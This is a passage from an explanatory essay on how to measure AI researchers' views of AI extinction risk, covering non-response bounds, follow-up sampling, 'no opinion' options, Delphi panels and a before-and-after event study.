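| Whole-group | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |
| No-objection | (60 + 850) ÷ 1,000 | 91% |

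The bounds are 6% and 91%, which are 85 points apart because 85% of the researchers did not reply. The bounds for Cook's abstracts are about 66 points apart.

The no-objection figure also depends on which claim the analyst starts from. In the table, the claim is that the chance is at least 10%, and all 850 missing researchers are counted as agreeing. An analyst who starts from the claim that the chance is below 10% can count the same 850 people as agreeing, add the 90 who replied with a lower number, and report 94% agreement. The problem does not arise in the same way for climate, where most people on both sides of the argument accept that one view prevails among scientists.

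AI Impacts applies similar worst-case reasoning to the few people who quit its survey or skipped a question about extinction. Even if they were all less concerned than everyone who answered, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. This method is informative when few answers are missing, but it would allow almost any median if it were applied to the 85% who never replied.

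To get an estimate from the bounds, an analyst has to assume how likely concerned researchers are to reply compared with the rest. The correction for unequal speaking, used earlier for the climate abstracts, works here too. The observed odds of concern among those who replied are 60 to 90, or 2 to 3. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true odds are half that, or 1 to 3, and the true share is 25%. The last two columns of the next table show the reply rates that each assumption implies.

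| Researchers giving at least 10% were | True share | Their reply rate | Reply rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely to reply | 18% | 33% | 11% |
| Twice as likely | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Half as likely | 57% | 10.5% | 21% |
| A third as likely | 67% | 9% | 27% |

Concerned researchers are either a two-thirds majority or fewer than one in five, depending on the assumption. Corrections of this size made little difference to the climate figure because almost all the abstracts that took a position agreed, but AI researchers who answer surveys are much more divided.

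The extreme rows are probably wrong. The largest difference Grace and colleagues found between people who replied and people who didn't was a shortage of industry researchers among those who replied, a ratio of about 1.6. If opinion about the risk affected replies that much, the true share would be between 29% and 52%. There is little reason to expect a much larger effect, since the invitation did not mention risk. So 30% to 50% is a reasonable guess for the share if all the researchers had answered in 2023, but no measurement supports it.

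### Following up a sample of those who did not reply

A team can replace this guess with a measurement by following up with some of the people who did not respond. *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946), by the US Census Bureau statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, proposed posting questionnaires to a large sample, because post was cheap, and then sending interviewers to a random selection of the people who had not returned them. Interviews cost far more, but a modest number is enough.

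Let r be the share of people who replied at first, p₁ the rate of agreement among them, and p₂ the rate of agreement in the follow-up sample. Then:

overall agreement = r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₂

For an invented example, take the 2023 survey with 15% replying and 40% of them giving at least a 10% chance. Suppose the team then picks 300 of the researchers who didn't reply at random, gets answers from all of them, and finds that 25% give at least 10%. The estimate for the whole group is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 27%, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Together, those 300 answers would count more than five times as much as the first 2,778, because they represent 85% of the researchers.

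Cost need not be an obstacle. AI Impacts estimates that it paid respondents about $100,000, at $50 each. The same amount would pay 200 people $500 each, and the margin of error would rise only to about 5 points. To use the formula, AI Impacts would have to choose these people at random from those who had ignored the ordinary invitation. Another reminder to everyone would mostly bring in the people who were easiest to persuade.

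The hard part is getting nearly everyone in the follow-up sample to answer. If only 60% of them did, 34% of all the researchers would still be unrepresented. With the same invented answers, the bounds would run from 19% to 53%. That range is much narrower than 6% to 91%, but it still includes 50%, so it wouldn't show whether concerned researchers are a majority.

Even if every missing researcher answers the follow-up, the survey can overestimate how many already put the risk at 10% or more. Someone who ignored the first email because the subject had never interested them may well answer for $500, and will then have to give a number. Suppose that half of the missing researchers have a view and 30% of those put the risk at 10% or more, while the other half have never thought about it and 20% of them would still give such a number. Then 25% of the missing researchers answer 10% or more, as before,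 and the estimate is still 27%. That is a correct estimate of how many researchers would answer at least 10% if asked, but it is too high for how many already held that opinion, since some formed theirs while filling in the form.

### Letting people say they have no opinion

The obvious solution is to let respondents say that they have no opinion, which survey researchers have tested on the general public for decades. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act" (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

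Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many such comparisons on real issues for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Offering a "don't know" option typically moved around a fifth of the sample into it, and the balance of opinion among the rest usually changed little. If AI researchers behaved the same way, the 40% would stay about the same but describe a smaller group.

However, a "no opinion" option may hide opinions that people do have. Jon Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). People with less education were especially likely to choose the option, and people chose it more often for questions late in the interview. Leaving it out did not make the recorded opinions less consistent over time. They concluded that many people who choose "no opinion" have one but want to avoid the effort of working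 it out. A busy professor halfway through a 16-minute survey might well do the same.

These results come from members of the public answering mostly political questions, so they may not carry over to AI researchers estimating a probability. A survey team could test this by including a no-opinion option on a random half of its questionnaires. The team should ideally offer several versions of the option, because "I have not thought about this", "nobody can know this" and "the question makes no sense" are different answers. The second is a stated view, and the analyst should count it as uncertain. The team could still ask anyone who chose the first for a best guess and record it separately.

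Asking for reasons also helps to identify ratings that look meaningful but carry little information. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks, including harm to AI systems themselves. The scoring guide had no column for that harm, so the team told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to apply that column rather than a judgement of how important the risk was. The team left this risk out of its main chart.

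Even a survey without such options can be informative if it reports results by how much respondents had thought about the subject. AI Impacts does this in part, but it compares people who had thought a lot with people who had thought a little and leaves out everyone who chose "a moderate amount", which seems to be about a third of respondents. Publishing the number of people at each of the five levels, and the share at each level who gave at least 10%, would be more useful. Readers could then decide how much thought an expert opinion requires.

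### Asking again after hearing the arguments

Some researchers without a view could form one if someone showed them the arguments. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a way to do this with voters, which he called deliberative polling. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts from opposing sides, and then ask the original questions again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the whole population would think if it had looked into the subject.

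Saeri and colleagues used a related procedure called the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts rated the risks and explained their ratings, read one another's anonymous explanations, and could then revise. Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to the most eminent person on the panel. Saeri and colleagues also wanted to remove disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition, which are common in discussions of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. These estimates can't be compared with the extinction figures, because a catastrophe here meant more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. People who agree to rate two dozen AI risks three times are also likely to be more interested in the subject than the average AI researcher,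 so the panel can't show what researchers who have stated no position would conclude.

For a small study at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a public event in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from around 50% to around 70%.

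| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well and people who did not gave similar estimates. Afterwards, most newcomers had changed theirs, but eight of the ten self-described experts had not. This may explain how AI researchers who had hardly thought about the risk could give the same median answer as everyone else. An estimate of 5% based on years of reading is less likely to change within an hour than the same estimate given on a whim.

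The direction of the change is much less informative. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and few of them were AI researchers. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. If a sceptic had given the talk, the newcomers might have moved the other way. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, but being more confident after an hour of hearing mostly one person's case doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

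A study of AI researchers could avoid most of these problems by recruiting a random sample, giving the cases for and against concern equal time, and randomizing their order. It would also need a comparison group that answered twice without hearing either case. The material would have to be longer than the short readings in Field's experiment, which were mostly warnings and hardly changed anyone's views. If researchers who had not thought about the risk changed their answers substantially and in a consistent direction, their original answers were a poor guide to what they would conclude. If their answers did not change, there would be little reason to treat the original ones differently from anyone else's.

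### Whether unexamined opinions should count

The best reason to leave out unexamined opinions is that the people who gave them did not claim to have a view. Reporting their answers as expert assessments credits them with work they say they have not done. These answers are also the most likely to depend on the wording of the question. People listen to experts because experts have examined something that others have not, which isn't true of a machine translation specialist who first considered human extinction while filling out a questionnaire.

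AI Impacts gives two reasons to count them anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about existential risk. That claim was about the whole profession, so testing it requires ordinary researchers' answers, even rough ones. The second is that governments have to guess how dangerous a technology will be whenever they decide to speed it up or slow it down. AI Impacts would rather they used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It adds that the right response to such rough numbers is often to analyse the danger properly instead of acting on the exact figures.

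Leaving these people out can also bias the result, because many of those who have thought most about AI risk did so because it already worried them. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while people in industry leaned towards agreeing. In the same survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and someone who believes that has a sensible reason not to spend time on the subject. Few physicists have thought much about the latest perpetual motion machine, but they are well informed when they dismiss it, because established laws rule it out. No such law rules out catastrophic risk from AI, so an AI researcher who dismisses it may be much less well informed, but can still be drawing on knowledge of how the systems work.

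Which answers to include depends on what the figure is for. A survey of how common concern is among AI researchers should count everyone who answers, because people can worry about a risk without having thought much about it. Anyone using the answers as evidence of how large the danger is should rely on people who have studied it, while allowing for how their reasons for studying it may affect their answers. Answers from people who haven't examined the question should get very little weight, because adding more of them makes the average more precise without adding much evidence about the danger.

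A survey team can publish the counts for both groups instead of choosing one. Suppose that 1,000 researchers answer, and 400 of them have thought enough to have their own views. Of these, 200 put the risk at 10% or more, as do 200 of the other 600. Then 40% of all respondents put the risk at 10% or more, 50% of those with their own views do, and 20% of all respondents both have their own views and put the risk that high. A newspaper could use any of these three figures in a headline, so the survey report should print them together.
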